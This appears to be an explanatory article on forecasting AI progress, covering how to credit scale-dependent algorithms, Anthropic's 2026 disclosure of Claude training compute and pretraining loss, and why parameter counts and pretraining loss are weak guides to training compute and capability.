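Savings that grow with compute are easy to misuse in a forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that forecasts in which AI improves its own algorithms on fixed hardware should measure a new algorithm at the compute available when researchers found it. Measuring at a later, larger budget counts gains from scaling up as gains from the algorithm. By the printed constants, the reallocation's apparent value rises tenfold when compute rises a thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^24. Davidson thinks this bias is small in practice because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every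 few months.

### What a parameter count reveals

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 scaling study, corrected outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude models. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The same day, McCandlish announced that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders had assumed far more, and algorithmic progress had contributed more than growth in compute.

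Willison (2025) quotes a writer who received an earlier correction of this kind, in which Anthropic explained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Forecasters who know a model's training compute still need to assume a ratio of training tokens to parameters to work out its size. Since C = 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is tokens, the size is the square root of C/(6M), where M is the ratio. For 10^26 operations, that gives 910 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and 180 billion at 500. Kaplan's 2020 rule would give 34 trillion. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov lowered a guess at the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the disclosure, from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, partly because he halved the assumed ratio from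 120 to 60. Both numbers are guesses, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how much the ratio matters.

Estimating training compute from parameter count is even less reliable. Three encoders of almost the same size and design differ 200-fold in training compute. Einarsson's 136-million-parameter Icelandic encoder took about 9 × 10^18 operations at 80 tokens per parameter, NorBERTo-base, at 150 million parameters, took 2 × 10^20, and ModernBERT-base, at 149 million, took 1.8 × 10^21.

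A model's active parameter count gives a good estimate of the compute needed to run it, and its total parameter count a good estimate of the memory needed to hold it. If the developer also reports the number of tokens processed in training, parameter count gives the training compute. Within one family of models trained on the same text with the same recipe, it also gives the likely ranking of their scores.

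It is a much weaker guide to ability across families, and even models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses are almost identical. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. The difference came from later reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than any of them but scored 137, above GPT-4o and below o1 and o3.

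Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's published figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Bigger models, more text or better algorithms could each explain the change, and a forecaster would need each model's parameter and token counts to begin separating these causes.
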